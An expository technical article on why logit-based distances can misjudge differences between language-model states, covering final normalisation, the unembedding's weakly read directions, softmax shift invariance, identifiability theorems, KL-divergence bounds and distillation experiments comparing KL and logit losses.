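# Softmax shift invariance, final normalisation and the unembedding null space as blind spots of logit-based metrics

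## From hidden state to prediction, and what each step discards

A language model is a neural network that takes a text as input and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which often has 50,000 to 150,000 entries or more. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn the text into vectors, one per token, and revise those vectors layer by layer. After the final layer, the last token's vector becomes a prediction in three steps. First, a normalisation brings the vector to a standard length. Then a matrix called the unembedding turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one.

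Researchers often compare two internal states of a model, or measure the effect of editing one, by computing the logits for both states and taking the distance between them. This distance can be large even when the two states give exactly the same probabilities, and small even when they favour different tokens. Which mismatches can occur depends on what the final normalisation, the unembedding and the softmax each discard, most of which can be worked out algebraically.

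### The residual stream

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of a transformer's interior. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts as the token's embedding, looked up in a table. Each layer computes an output from the stream and adds it back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all the layer outputs so far. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer subtracts it. The stream has $d$ coordinates, where $d$ ranges from some hundreds in small models into the tens of thousands in large ones.

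The residual stream after the last layer is the final hidden state, $r$. The remaining steps compute the next-token prediction only from $r$ at the last position of the text, so this vector must contain everything the layers contribute to that prediction.

### The final normalisation

Layer outputs pile up in the residual stream and its length grows with depth, so transformers rescale it before using it. The rescaling just before the unembedding is the final normalisation, and it comes in two versions. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one, LayerNorm, to make training faster and more stable:

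$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r-m\mathbf 1}{\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the $d$ coordinates of $r$, $s^2$ is their variance, $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned in training and are the same for every input. The small constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$ according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), only prevents division by zero.

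Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that LayerNorm would work as well without subtracting the mean, and proposed RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates and does nothing else:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(r)=\gamma\odot\frac{r}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i r_i^2+\epsilon}}$$

GPT-2 and the Pythia models, two families that interpretability researchers use a lot, have LayerNorm. Llama, Mistral and Qwen have RMSNorm.

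Both versions discard the length of the state. If every coordinate of $r$ doubles, the mean, the standard deviation and the root mean square double too, and the factor of two cancels. Any other positive factor also cancels, while a negative one flips the sign of the result. The cancellation is only approximate because of $\epsilon$, since multiplying the state by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\epsilon$ by $c^2$. Doubling a state whose coordinates have variance one changes the normalised result by about four parts in a million, which is negligible.

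LayerNorm also discards the mean of the hidden state's coordinates by subtracting it, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the output. The states (1, 2, 3), (2, 4, 6) and (11, 12, 13) all become (−1.22, 0, 1.22) before LayerNorm applies $\gamma$ and $\beta$. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so it maps the first two states to (0.46, 0.93, 1.39) but maps (11, 12, 13) to (0.91, 1.00, 1.08).

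*On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes LayerNorm geometrically. Subtracting the mean projects the state onto the hyperplane perpendicular to $\mathbf 1$, and the division then rescales the projection to length $\sqrt d$. LayerNorm therefore discards two of the state's $d$ degrees of freedom, its mean and the length of its projection, while RMSNorm discards only the state's length. The trained vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ cannot restore what is lost. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) points out that these vectors are fixed, whereas the mean and the length vary from state to state.

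Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, and found that on average the hidden states had no component along $\mathbf 1$ even before normalisation, so subtracting the mean removes almost nothing from the states that models typically produce. The subtraction can still matter when an experimenter edits states by hand. Adding a constant to every coordinate of the final hidden state has no effect in GPT-2 but can change the prediction in Llama.

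The trained vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ need no separate treatment from here on, which leaves only the standardised state $u$. Multiplying each coordinate by its entry in $\gamma$ is a linear operation, so it can be folded into the next matrix. The vector $\beta$ adds the same vector to the logits for every input, so it cancels when one set of logits is subtracted from another.

### The unembedding

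The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row $w_t$ per vocabulary token and one column per coordinate of the state. The logit of token $t$ is the dot product of $w_t$ with $u$, so it is high when $u$ has a large component in the direction of $w_t$. The matrix maps 768 numbers to 50,257 in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 to 128,256 in Llama-3.1-8B.

The null space of a matrix is the set of vectors it maps to zero, and the directions in it are the ones the matrix discards. The unembedding has more rows than columns, so it need not have any null directions, unlike a matrix with more columns than rows, which always does. In the smallest GPT-2, a null direction would have to be perpendicular to all 50,257 token rows, each of which has 768 coordinates. This can happen only if the rows all lie in a subspace of fewer than 768 dimensions, which training gives no reason to expect. Normally, the unembedding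 maps only the zero vector to zero and loses no information, so anyone who has the logits and the matrix can solve for $u$.

What the unembedding does instead is shrink some directions far more than others. The singular value decomposition (SVD) makes this precise. It exists for every matrix and writes $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sigma_1 a_1v_1^{\top}+\sigma_2 a_2v_2^{\top}+\cdots+\sigma_d a_dv_d^{\top}$$

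The singular directions $v_1,\dots,v_d$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of states. The vectors $a_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors in the space of logits, each a pattern of increases and decreases across the vocabulary. The singular values $\sigma_i$ are nonnegative and, by convention, ordered from largest to smallest. A unit step along $v_i$ changes the logits by $\sigma_i a_i$, so $\sigma_i$ is the factor by which the matrix stretches that direction. An exact null direction has $\sigma_i=0$. If $\sigma_i$ is small but positive, a unit step along $v_i$ still changes the logits slightly.

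The weakly read directions are those with the smallest singular values. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) called the space these directions span an "effective null space", and were surprised that a map into so many more dimensions has one. Other papers call it the dark space. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that embeddings and unembeddings mostly use a fairly small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, and thought other layers were free to store information in the rest.

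An effective null space is approximate and has no natural edge, so each author has to choose a cutoff. Stolfo and colleagues took the bottom 12 of 768 directions in the smallest GPT-2 and the bottom 40 of 4,096 in LLaMA2 7B, around one per cent. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, took the bottom five per cent, or 205 directions in a model with 4,096. A few directions come close to exact zeros because the entry of $\gamma$ for some coordinate is almost zero, so the normalisation nearly removes that coordinate before the unembedding is applied. Xu found two or three such cases among the weakly read directions of each of two Qwen3 models.

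### The softmax

The softmax turns the logits $\ell$ into probabilities:

$$p_t=\frac{e^{\ell_t}}{\sum_{s}e^{\ell_s}}$$

Adding a constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by $e^c$, which cancels. The logits (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) both give probabilities of about (0.665, 0.245, 0.090). *AutoTool* (2025) includes a lemma proving the converse, that two logit vectors have the same softmax output only if they differ by a constant. Since $\log(p_t/p_s)=\ell_t-\ell_s$, the probabilities determine every difference between two logits but not their common level. The softmax therefore discards exactly one of the logit vector's $V$ degrees of freedom, where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary.

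Softmax is sensitive to the scale of the logits. Doubling (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives probabilities of about (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), a much more confident prediction. The normalisation two steps earlier does discard scale, so the length of the final hidden state has no effect on the prediction.

Even if the unembedding $W$ had an exact null space, adding a vector from it to the final hidden state would change the prediction, unless the scale of the normalisation were held fixed. The normalisation comes before the unembedding and divides by the length of the whole state, including the part that $W$ maps to zero. Wendler (2024) worked out this effect in a short note, *Confidence regulation using null-space of output embeddings*. If the state has length 3 and a layer adds a perpendicular null vector of length 4, the new length is 5, and every logit shrinks to three fifths of its old value. The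 logits (2, 1, 0) become (1.2, 0.6, 0), which keeps the tokens in the same order but flattens their probabilities to about (0.54, 0.30, 0.16).

The constant that the softmax discards may differ from state to state. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization*, Kadav, Flores and colleagues (2026) use this to rewrite the unembedding before they compress it. They subtract one fixed vector $a$ from every row of $W$, which lowers every logit by $a\cdot u$. This amount depends on the state but is the same for all tokens, so the probabilities stay exactly the same. In numerical checks on unembeddings from six models, the rewritten matrices reproduced the original predictions to within a KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two distributions) of about $10^{-9}$, effectively zero. Ba and colleagues (2016) had noted, similarly, that adding a vector to every row of the weights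 that feed a LayerNorm leaves its output unchanged.

The predictions therefore do not depend on the part that all token rows share. Two models could give the same probabilities for every text and still differ in this shared part, and the distances between their raw logits would then differ.

Some recent architectures are an exception. Google's Gemma 4 passes the logits through a tanh function that squeezes large values towards a limit before the softmax. The softmax still cancels a constant added after the tanh, but a constant added before it pushes all the logits into a flatter part of the curve and changes the gaps between them. Subtracting a common vector from the rows of $W$ can therefore change the predictions. Kadav and colleagues had to add the subtracted amount back before the tanh to keep the predictions intact.

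These exact statements are about the final hidden state. A state from an earlier layer still has to pass through nonlinear layers. For such states, *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) defines "prediction-null" directions as those in which a very small step leaves the logits unchanged to first order, apart from a constant added to every logit. This property is weaker because it holds near one state for one text and may fail for larger steps, whereas the softmax cancels a constant of any size for every text.

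### Measuring the difference between two predictions

The simplest way to compare two logit vectors $\ell$ and $\ell'$ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. For (2, 1, 0) and (12, 11, 10) it is $\sqrt{300}$, or about 17.3, although the predictions are identical. Vocabulary centring fixes this by subtracting from each logit vector its mean over the tokens. Both vectors become (1, 0, −1), so the distance between them is zero. Subtracting the mean row of $W$ from every row gives the same centred logits, since this is the rewriting of Kadav and colleagues with a particular choice of $a$.

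The Euclidean distance between two vocabulary-centred logit vectors is the logit distance. It is zero exactly when the two predictions are the same, and *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026), a paper on unstable reasoning in language models, adopts it for that reason. (Xu uses its square.) It is related to the raw distance by

$$\|\ell-\ell'\|^2=(\text{logit distance})^2+V\,(\bar\ell-\bar\ell')^2$$

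where $\bar\ell$ and $\bar\ell'$ are the two means. The factor $V$ makes the last term treacherous. With three tokens an offset of 10 was enough for a distance of 17.3. With GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, an offset of only 0.1 contributes a distance of about 22 on its own.

Vocabulary centring is easily confused with input centring, which subtracts from each vector the mean vector over a set of texts. Input centring removes what all the texts have in common, which can include components that affect the prediction.

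Cosine similarity is the other common choice. It is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Adding the same constant to every raw logit changes the cosine even though the softmax probabilities stay the same. For the pair above, the cosine is 0.82 before centring and 1 after. If one logit vector is instead a positive multiple of the other, their cosine is 1, but their probabilities generally differ.

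One can also skip the logits and compare the probabilities. The usual measure is the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_t p_t\log\frac{p_t}{p'_t}$$

which is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric: the first distribution supplies the weights, so a token that $p$ considers very unlikely hardly enters the sum. Ba and colleagues call it a natural way to measure how far apart two models are when their outputs are probabilities. The table compares the logits (2, 1, 0) with four other vectors.

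| Second logit vector | Its probabilities | Raw distance | Logit distance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 11, 10) | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 17.3 | 0 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 2.24 | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 0.245, 0.665, 0.090 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0, 1) | 0.665, 0.090, 0.245 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.15 |

Centring completely fixes the first row but does not help with the other three. Those three are all at the same logit distance from (2, 1, 0), yet their KL divergences differ almost threefold. Swapping the logits of the two most probable tokens changes the prediction much more than swapping those of the two least probable, but Euclidean distance weights all tokens equally.

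A logit-based metric can thus go wrong in two ways, which need different fixes. It can overcount, giving a large difference where the prediction is the same or nearly the same. The raw distance of 17.3 is the clearest example. It can also undercount, giving little weight to a difference that changes the prediction.

A small example shows that a large change in the logits can affect the prediction less than a small one. It ignores the final normalisation and uses a three-token unembedding with rows (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1) and (−6, 0). The columns sum to zero, so the logits are already centred. The singular directions are the two coordinate axes, with singular values of 7.35 and 0.14. The state (1, 0) has logits (3, 3, −6), which give the first two tokens a probability of almost one half each and the third a probability near zero. A step of length one along the strong direction doubles the logits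 to (6, 6, −12), a logit distance of 7.35, but barely changes the prediction because the third token's probability was already negligible. A step of the same length along the weak direction gives (3.1, 2.9, −6), a logit distance of only 0.14, but moves the tied tokens to about 55 and 45 per cent. The KL divergence is about 0.0005 for the step along the strong direction and 0.005 for the step along the weak one.

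Invented numbers show only that this mismatch is possible. A trained unembedding might keep its likely tokens well apart along the strong directions, in which case a small change in the logits would nearly always produce a small change in the prediction. But a version of the mismatch does occur in practice. Kadav and colleagues stored the unembedding of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, with only four bits per weight. Before doing so, they tried several of the equivalent rewritings and kept the one whose rounded version stayed closest to the original predictions. With the simplest rounding method, this reduced the KL divergence from the original model from 1.23 to 0.35. Their analysis of the remaining errors on this model found that predictions could move closer to the original even when the total logit error grew, because the error on the likely tokens had shrunk.

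Researchers still use logit distances, mainly because they take little compute. Measuring what each candidate edit does to the prediction requires another evaluation of the model, as Xu notes, whereas the edit that minimises a distance often has a closed formula. Logits also give states a shared set of coordinates, one per token. The logit lens makes it possible to compare states from different layers in these coordinates, by applying the final normalisation and the unembedding to the state at an earlier layer. The algebra of the three steps is undisputed, but researchers disagree about which of the differences that remain after those steps should count towards a distance, and how heavily.

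## The view that a distance should ignore whatever the prediction ignores

On the simplest view, a distance between models should count every difference that changes the prediction and no others. If two models give the same probabilities after every text, no test of their predictions can distinguish them, and a nonzero distance between them reflects only a difference in how they represent the same predictions. On this view, the logit distance is better for ignoring whatever the softmax discards.

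"Notation" is meant fairly literally, because there are many ways to write down one model. Suppose someone multiplies one entry of $\gamma$ by ten and divides the matching column of the unembedding by ten. The two changes cancel in every logit. Yet two normalised states that differed only in that coordinate are now ten times as far apart. In general, any invertible matrix $A$ gives such a rewriting. It replaces each normalised state $u$ by $Au$ and each token row $w_t$ by $A^{-\top}w_t$, and the logits stay the same because

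$$(A^{-\top}w_t)\cdot(Au)=w_t\cdot u$$

Euclidean distances and cosines between states depend on the choice of $A$, even though the model's predictions give no reason to prefer one choice over another. The logit distance is the same for every $A$.

### When equal predictions force matching states

Rewriting is one way to produce two models with the same predictions. A theorem that Roeder, Metz and Kingma published in 2021 says that, under one condition, it is the only way. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, restate it and build on it. Take two models whose states have the same number of dimensions $d$. After text $x$ their normalised states are $u(x)$ and $u'(x)$, and their token rows are $w_t$ and $w'_t$. If both models meet the condition and give every token the same probability after every text, then there is a single invertible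 matrix $A$ such that

$$u(x)=A\,u'(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad w_t-w_s=A^{-\top}(w'_t-w'_s)$$

for all texts $x$ and all pairs of tokens $t$ and $s$. The converse holds too. The name for this result is linear identifiability: the predictions determine the states up to an invertible linear map. The second equation concerns only differences between rows, since the softmax cancels whatever all the rows share.

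If the two models assign equal probabilities, their log ratios are also equal, so $(w_t-w_s)\cdot u(x)=(w'_t-w'_s)\cdot u'(x)$. Let $L$ be the square matrix whose columns are the differences $w_t-w_s$ for a fixed pivot token $s$ and $d$ other tokens $t$, and let $L'$ be the matrix for the same tokens in the second model. Then $L^\top u(x)=L'^\top u'(x)$. If $L$ is invertible, $u(x)=L^{-\top}L'^\top u'(x)$. The matrix $L^{-\top}L'^\top$ depends only on the two unembeddings, so it is the same for every text.

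The condition, called diversity, guarantees that some choice of tokens makes $L$ invertible. It requires the centred logit vectors, taken over all texts, to span $d$ dimensions, which is possible only if the row differences and the states each span the whole state space. This rules out any direction $v$ perpendicular to every row difference $w_t-w_s$. If such a direction existed, a model could add a different multiple of $v$ to the normalised state for each text without changing its predictions, so no comparison of predictions could recover those multiples. Such a direction need not lie in the null space of $W$. The rows may all have the same nonzero component along $v$, in which case adding a multiple of $v$ shifts every logit equally and the softmax cancels the shift.

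Nielsen and colleagues consider this a mild restriction, since one can drop the directions that don't affect the prediction and apply the theorem to the rest. The vocabulary must also have at least $d+1$ tokens, which language models easily satisfy. But diversity is a yes-or-no condition, so a model in which some direction has a singular value of 0.001 meets it just as well as one in which every direction strongly affects the prediction.

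A serious objection to treating all rewritings as equal is that gradient descent is sensitive to unequal stretching. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) therefore wanted a similarity measure to ignore rotations and uniform rescaling but not unequal stretching, an argument Nielsen and colleagues acknowledge. In the tenfold example above, the gradient for the rewritten model's shrunken column is ten times larger, and each unit of change in that column moves the logits ten times as much, so one step of plain gradient descent has a hundred times the effect along that coordinate. The two versions make the same predictions now but would diverge with further training. Whether that matters depends on the question, and Nielsen and colleagues say only that linear invariance fits theirs, which is about what a trained model predicts.

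### The logit distance between two models

To compare two whole models, Nielsen and colleagues average the squared logit distance over texts:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb E_x\,\|\ell(x)-\ell'(x)\|^2$$

Both logit vectors are centred by subtracting their mean over the vocabulary. The distance $d_{\text{logit}}$ is provably a metric on the models' predictions. Unlike the KL divergence, it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality.

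The formula uses logits, but its value depends only on the probabilities. For each text it equals the Aitchison distance, which statisticians use for data made up of shares of a whole, such as the mineral composition of a rock. The Aitchison distance compares the ratio of every pair of shares:

$$d_a(p,p')=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2V}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl(\log\frac{p_j}{p_i}-\log\frac{p'_j}{p'_i}\Bigr)^2}$$

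The proof that the two are equal uses the difference of the centred logits, $\delta=\ell-\ell'$. Since $\log(p_j/p_i)=\ell_j-\ell_i$, each term in the sum is $(\delta_j-\delta_i)^2$. Expanding the squares and summing gives $2V\sum_i\delta_i^2-2\bigl(\sum_i\delta_i\bigr)^2$. The second term is zero because centred logits sum to zero, and dividing by $2V$ leaves $\|\delta\|^2$. For the logits (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0), $\delta$ is (1, −1, 0). The squared differences over ordered pairs add up to 12, a sixth of that is 2, and the square root is 1.41, which equals $\|\delta\|$.

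Anyone with the full probabilities of two models can therefore compute the logit distance between them without their weights. The formula weights every pair of tokens equally, however improbable both are. The guarantees below depend on this equal weighting, though critics would prefer to weight tokens by probability.

### What a small logit distance guarantees

Two separately trained models never agree exactly, so the theorem is of little practical use unless an approximate version holds. Nielsen and colleagues prove two. The first uses canonical correlation analysis, a standard way to test whether two sets of vectors are linearly related. It looks for one direction in each model's state space such that the projections of the states correlate as strongly as possible across texts. It then repeats the search in the remaining directions until it has $d$ correlations, each between 0 and 1. Their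 mean, $m_{\text{CCA}}$, is 1 exactly when one set of states is a linear transformation of the other. The bound is

$$m_{\text{CCA}}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{d\,\mu_d}$$

The quantity $\mu_d$ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's logits over texts. Those logits can vary in $d$ independent patterns, and $\mu_d$ is the variance along the pattern in which they vary least. It is small if changing the states along some direction barely changes the logits, if the states hardly vary along some direction, or both.

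The bound is much weaker when $\mu_d$ is small. In a hypothetical model with 1,000 dimensions and 50,000 tokens, a squared logit distance of 100 is a typical error of only 0.045 per logit. At that distance, the bound guarantees a mean correlation of at least 0.9 if $\mu_d$ is 1, but it guarantees nothing if $\mu_d$ is 0.1, because the right-hand side is then zero.

A finer version in the same paper locates the slack. With the correlations $\rho_i$ and the variances $\mu_i$ both ordered from largest to smallest,

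$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}(1-\rho_i^2)\,\mu_i\ \le\ d_{\text{logit}}^2$$

A low correlation adds a lot to the logit distance when its variance is large, but almost nothing when its variance is tiny. So two models can be close in logit distance and still be unrelated along a few directions that barely affect their logits. The inequality also limits how closely a smaller model can match its teacher's logits. A student with $d'$ dimensions has no correlations beyond the first $d'$, so its squared logit distance from the teacher is at least the sum of the remaining variances.

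Even perfect correlation does not ensure equal predictions. Nielsen and colleagues give an example with five labels and two dimensions, in which the second model rotates the first model's states by 45 degrees one way and its label vectors by 45 degrees the other way. Both sets correlate perfectly with the originals, yet inputs that the first model assigns to label 1 now go to label 2. They therefore define a second measure, $d_{\text{rep}}$, that ties the states to the unembedding. Each choice of a pivot and $d$ other tokens gives a matrix $L^{-\top}L'^\top$, as in the proof above. If the two models predict the same, every choice gives the same matrix, and it maps $u'(x)$ exactly onto $u(x)$. If they do not, the mapped states miss, and $d_{\text{rep}}$ is the root-mean-square miss over all choices and texts. It obeys

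$$d_{\text{rep}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2d}{V-1}}\;\frac{d_{\text{logit}}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value of any of the matrices $L$. The division has a simple reason. The matrix $L^\top$ stretches every vector by a factor of at least $\sigma_{\min}$, so a miss of length $e$ changes the logit differences by at least $\sigma_{\min}e$. Turned round, a known change in the logits allows a miss of at most that change divided by $\sigma_{\min}$. When $\sigma_{\min}$ falls from 1 to 0.01, the same logit distance allows a miss a hundred times as large.

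For a language model this second bound is probably vacuous. It requires every choice of tokens to give an invertible $L$, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the worst case over all of them. With 100 classes and 50 dimensions there are about $5\times10^{28}$ choices for each pivot, so Nielsen and colleagues estimated $d_{\text{rep}}$ from 200 random ones. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows vastly more choices, and some will almost certainly consist of tokens with nearly dependent rows. A remark in their appendix gives a more usable bound. The root-mean-square error of the best linear map from $u'(x)$ to $u(x)$ is at most $d_{\text{logit}}/\sigma_d$, where $\sigma_d$ is the smallest singular value of the centred unembedding itself. Unlike $m_{\text{CCA}}$, however, this error changes when someone rewrites the model in an equivalent form.

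### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The KL divergence also ignores everything the prediction ignores, but it does not have all the same guarantees. The squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence, so models that are close in logits are close in KL, though the converse can fail.

Two models can have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map can align their states. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs such pairs. In the first model, the tokens' unembedding rows all have the same length and point in different directions, and each text's state lies closest in angle to one of them. The second model shuffles the rows and moves each cluster of states along with its row. Every text keeps its most probable token, but the next most probable tokens change because each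 row has new neighbours. Lengthening all the rows while keeping the states fixed brings the top token's probability close to one in both models, so the KL divergence goes to zero while the states stay as badly matched as before. In a simulation, lengthening the rows from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the representational similarity $m_{\text{CCA}}$ never exceeded 0.001. The logit distance increases sixfold over the same range, because logits grow in proportion to the rows.

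So two models can both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have unrelated states. It is less clear whether training produces such pairs. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional states on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of photographs. Two runs reached almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the $m_{\text{CCA}}$ between them was 0.55. One placed the trucks between the automobiles and the ships, and the other placed them between the automobiles and the horses. This reordering is what the construction describes. But the KL divergence between the runs was large, about 1.1, so they show that models that perform almost equally well can have different states, not that models with a small KL divergence can. Ten classes also have little room in two dimensions except around a circle. In the same paper's synthetic experiments, wider networks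 were more alike.

If no token's probability ever falls below a floor $\tau$ in either model, the KL divergence does control the logit distance, as Nielsen and colleagues proved in 2026:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\ \le\ \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\;\mathrm{KL}$$

The factor in front is very large for a language model. With 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ can be at most 1/50,000. At that value, $\log\tau$ is −10.8 and the factor is about 23 million, so a KL divergence of 0.01 nats (natural-log units) limits the squared distance only to about 230,000. That allows a typical error of 2.2 per logit, enough to multiply or divide a token's odds by almost nine.

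This is the most favourable case, since the floor can be that high only if all tokens are equally likely. A floor of one in a billion, still generous for the least likely tokens, raises the bound to about 17 billion. But with log probabilities between −20.7 and 0, the squared distance cannot exceed about 21 million, whatever the KL divergence is. The KL bound is tighter than this limit only when the KL divergence is below $\tau V/4$, here about 0.00001 nats.

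A cleverer proof might remove the logarithm from the bound, but it could not remove the factor $1/\tau$. When an outcome's probability falls from $2\tau$ to $\tau$, the squared difference of log probabilities is at least 0.48 for any $\tau$, while the KL divergence is at most $1.4\tau$.

### The distillation experiments

In knowledge distillation, a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions, usually by minimising the KL divergence between them. If the theory is right, a student that minimises the logit distance should end up with states more like the teacher's. Nielsen and colleagues tested this on three classification tasks:

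- **Synthetic:** points on interleaved spirals in seven classes, with two-dimensional states.
- **CIFAR-100:** photographs in 100 classes, with 50-dimensional states. The teacher was a larger network than the students.
- **SUB:** generated pictures of birds from 33 species, with ten-dimensional states. Each picture also shows one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The teacher learned both species and attributes from labelled pictures.

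They trained five teachers per task and, for each teacher, five students with each of three losses: the KL divergence, the sum of absolute logit differences, and the squared logit distance. The absolute-difference loss tends to train more stably. On SUB they also fitted linear classifiers to the students' states to see whether they could still recover the attributes.

| Task | Student's loss | Label accuracy | Attribute accuracy | $m_{\text{CCA}}$ | $d_{\text{rep}}$ |
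|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | KL | 0.999 | – | 0.58 | 49.5 |
| | Absolute | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 1.44 |
| | Squared | 0.999 | – | 0.999 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL | 0.480 | – | 0.52 | 87.6 |
| | Absolute | 0.492 | – | 0.77 | 4.56 |
| | Squared | 0.493 | – | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| SUB | KL | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 3,100 |
| | Absolute | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 10.0 |
| | Squared | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 1.6 |

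On SUB, the KL students name the species slightly better than the others and even better than the teacher, at 0.91, but their states have lost nearly all linear trace of the attributes. Guessing would give an attribute accuracy of 0.03, and the teacher scores 0.92. In a further test on SUB that gave the students fewer dimensions than the teacher's ten, the KL students matched the teacher's species accuracy with three dimensions, whereas the logit students needed six. Adding dimensions raised attribute accuracy considerably for the logit students but hardly at all for the KL students. Naming the top species evidently takes few dimensions, and the KL loss did little to make the students reproduce the rest.

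A third theorem in the paper explains why the logit students keep the attributes. If a linear classifier can read a concept from the teacher's states, then some linear classifier on the student's states reproduces its output to within a KL divergence of $\tfrac12\|B\|^2d_{\text{logit}}^2$. Here $B$ holds the coefficients that express the concept's direction as a combination of label vectors, and $\|B\|$ is the largest factor by which $B$ stretches a vector. Concepts along weakly read directions need large coefficients, so the guarantee is weak for them.

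Part of the gap may come from optimisation rather than the choice of metric. On the synthetic data and SUB, the logit students ended up closer to the teacher, even in KL divergence, than the students trained to minimise KL divergence. On the synthetic data, the logit students' KL divergence was 0.006 with the absolute loss and 0.002 with the squared loss, compared with 0.046 for the KL students. The KL students had therefore not minimised their own loss, so those two tasks cannot show what a fully trained KL student would look like.

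All three tasks also have far fewer classes than a vocabulary has tokens, and Nielsen and colleagues leave language models to future work. They acknowledge that the unlikely labels may carry noise, in which case the logit distance pushes the student to copy it. This is a bigger concern for language models, because most of the vocabulary is implausible at any given position.

### The same distance from the geometry of concepts

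A separate line of work leads to the logit distance within a single model. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, asked which inner product, meaning which rule for computing lengths and angles, suits the space of token rows. The ordinary dot product has no special claim, for the reason given at the start: rewriting the model with a matrix $A$ changes the angles and leaves the predictions alone. They required that concepts which can vary freely of one another, such as male or female and English or French, come out perpendicular, and called any inner product with this property causal. They also assumed that the scores of a randomly drawn token on two such concepts are independent, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to be drawn. One solution is then

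$$\langle a,b\rangle_C=a^\top C^{-1}b,\qquad C=\frac1V\sum_t(w_t-\bar w)(w_t-\bar w)^\top$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean row and $C$ the covariance matrix of the rows.

This inner product also fixes the length of a change $\Delta$ in the normalised state. A state affects the prediction only through its dot products with token rows. In the space of token rows, the vector that has the same effect under the new rule is $C\Delta$, because $\langle C\Delta,w\rangle_C=\Delta^\top CC^{-1}w=\Delta\cdot w$. The squared length of the change is therefore

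$$\langle C\Delta,C\Delta\rangle_C=\Delta^\top C\,\Delta=\frac1V\sum_t\bigl((w_t-\bar w)\cdot\Delta\bigr)^2$$

Each term in the sum is the squared change in one vocabulary-centred logit, so the sum is the squared logit distance. The causal inner product therefore assigns a change of state a squared length equal to the squared logit distance divided by the vocabulary size. In the three-token example with rows (3, 0.1), (3, −0.1) and (−6, 0), a unit step has squared length 18 along the first axis and 0.0067 along the second. Multiplying these by the vocabulary size of three gives 54 and 0.02, the squares of the logit distances 7.35 and 0.14.

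Two different requirements lead to the same formula, which makes the logit distance look less arbitrary. But the covariance $C$ and the Aitchison distance both give every token in the vocabulary the same weight, so the agreement offers no independent support for that assumption.

Invariance also does not settle whether a distance should include the unembedding's own stretching, because the logits contain the same information about the prediction with or without it. The squared logit distance weights a change along a singular direction of the centred unembedding by the square of the singular value. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, point out that if a model stretches two directions by 100 and by 1, an error along the first counts 10,000 times as much as an equal error along the second. They study sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to describe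 each state as a sum of a few features. In synthetic tests with the same ratio between the largest and smallest stretch, they planted known features and measured how well the autoencoders recovered them, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the features lay in the coordinates before stretching, training on the logits scored 0.50 and training with the stretching removed scored 0.84. When the features lay in the stretched coordinates, training on the logits scored 0.84 and training with the stretching removed scored 0.48.

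### Where the guarantees stop

All of these theorems concern the state that enters the unembedding. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) note that extending them to earlier layers would require identifiability results for intermediate states, which remain an open problem. The logit lens also gives a logit distance between earlier states, but the central argument does not apply there. Two such states can have identical logit-lens outputs and still lead to different predictions, because the remaining layers may use information that does not affect those outputs.

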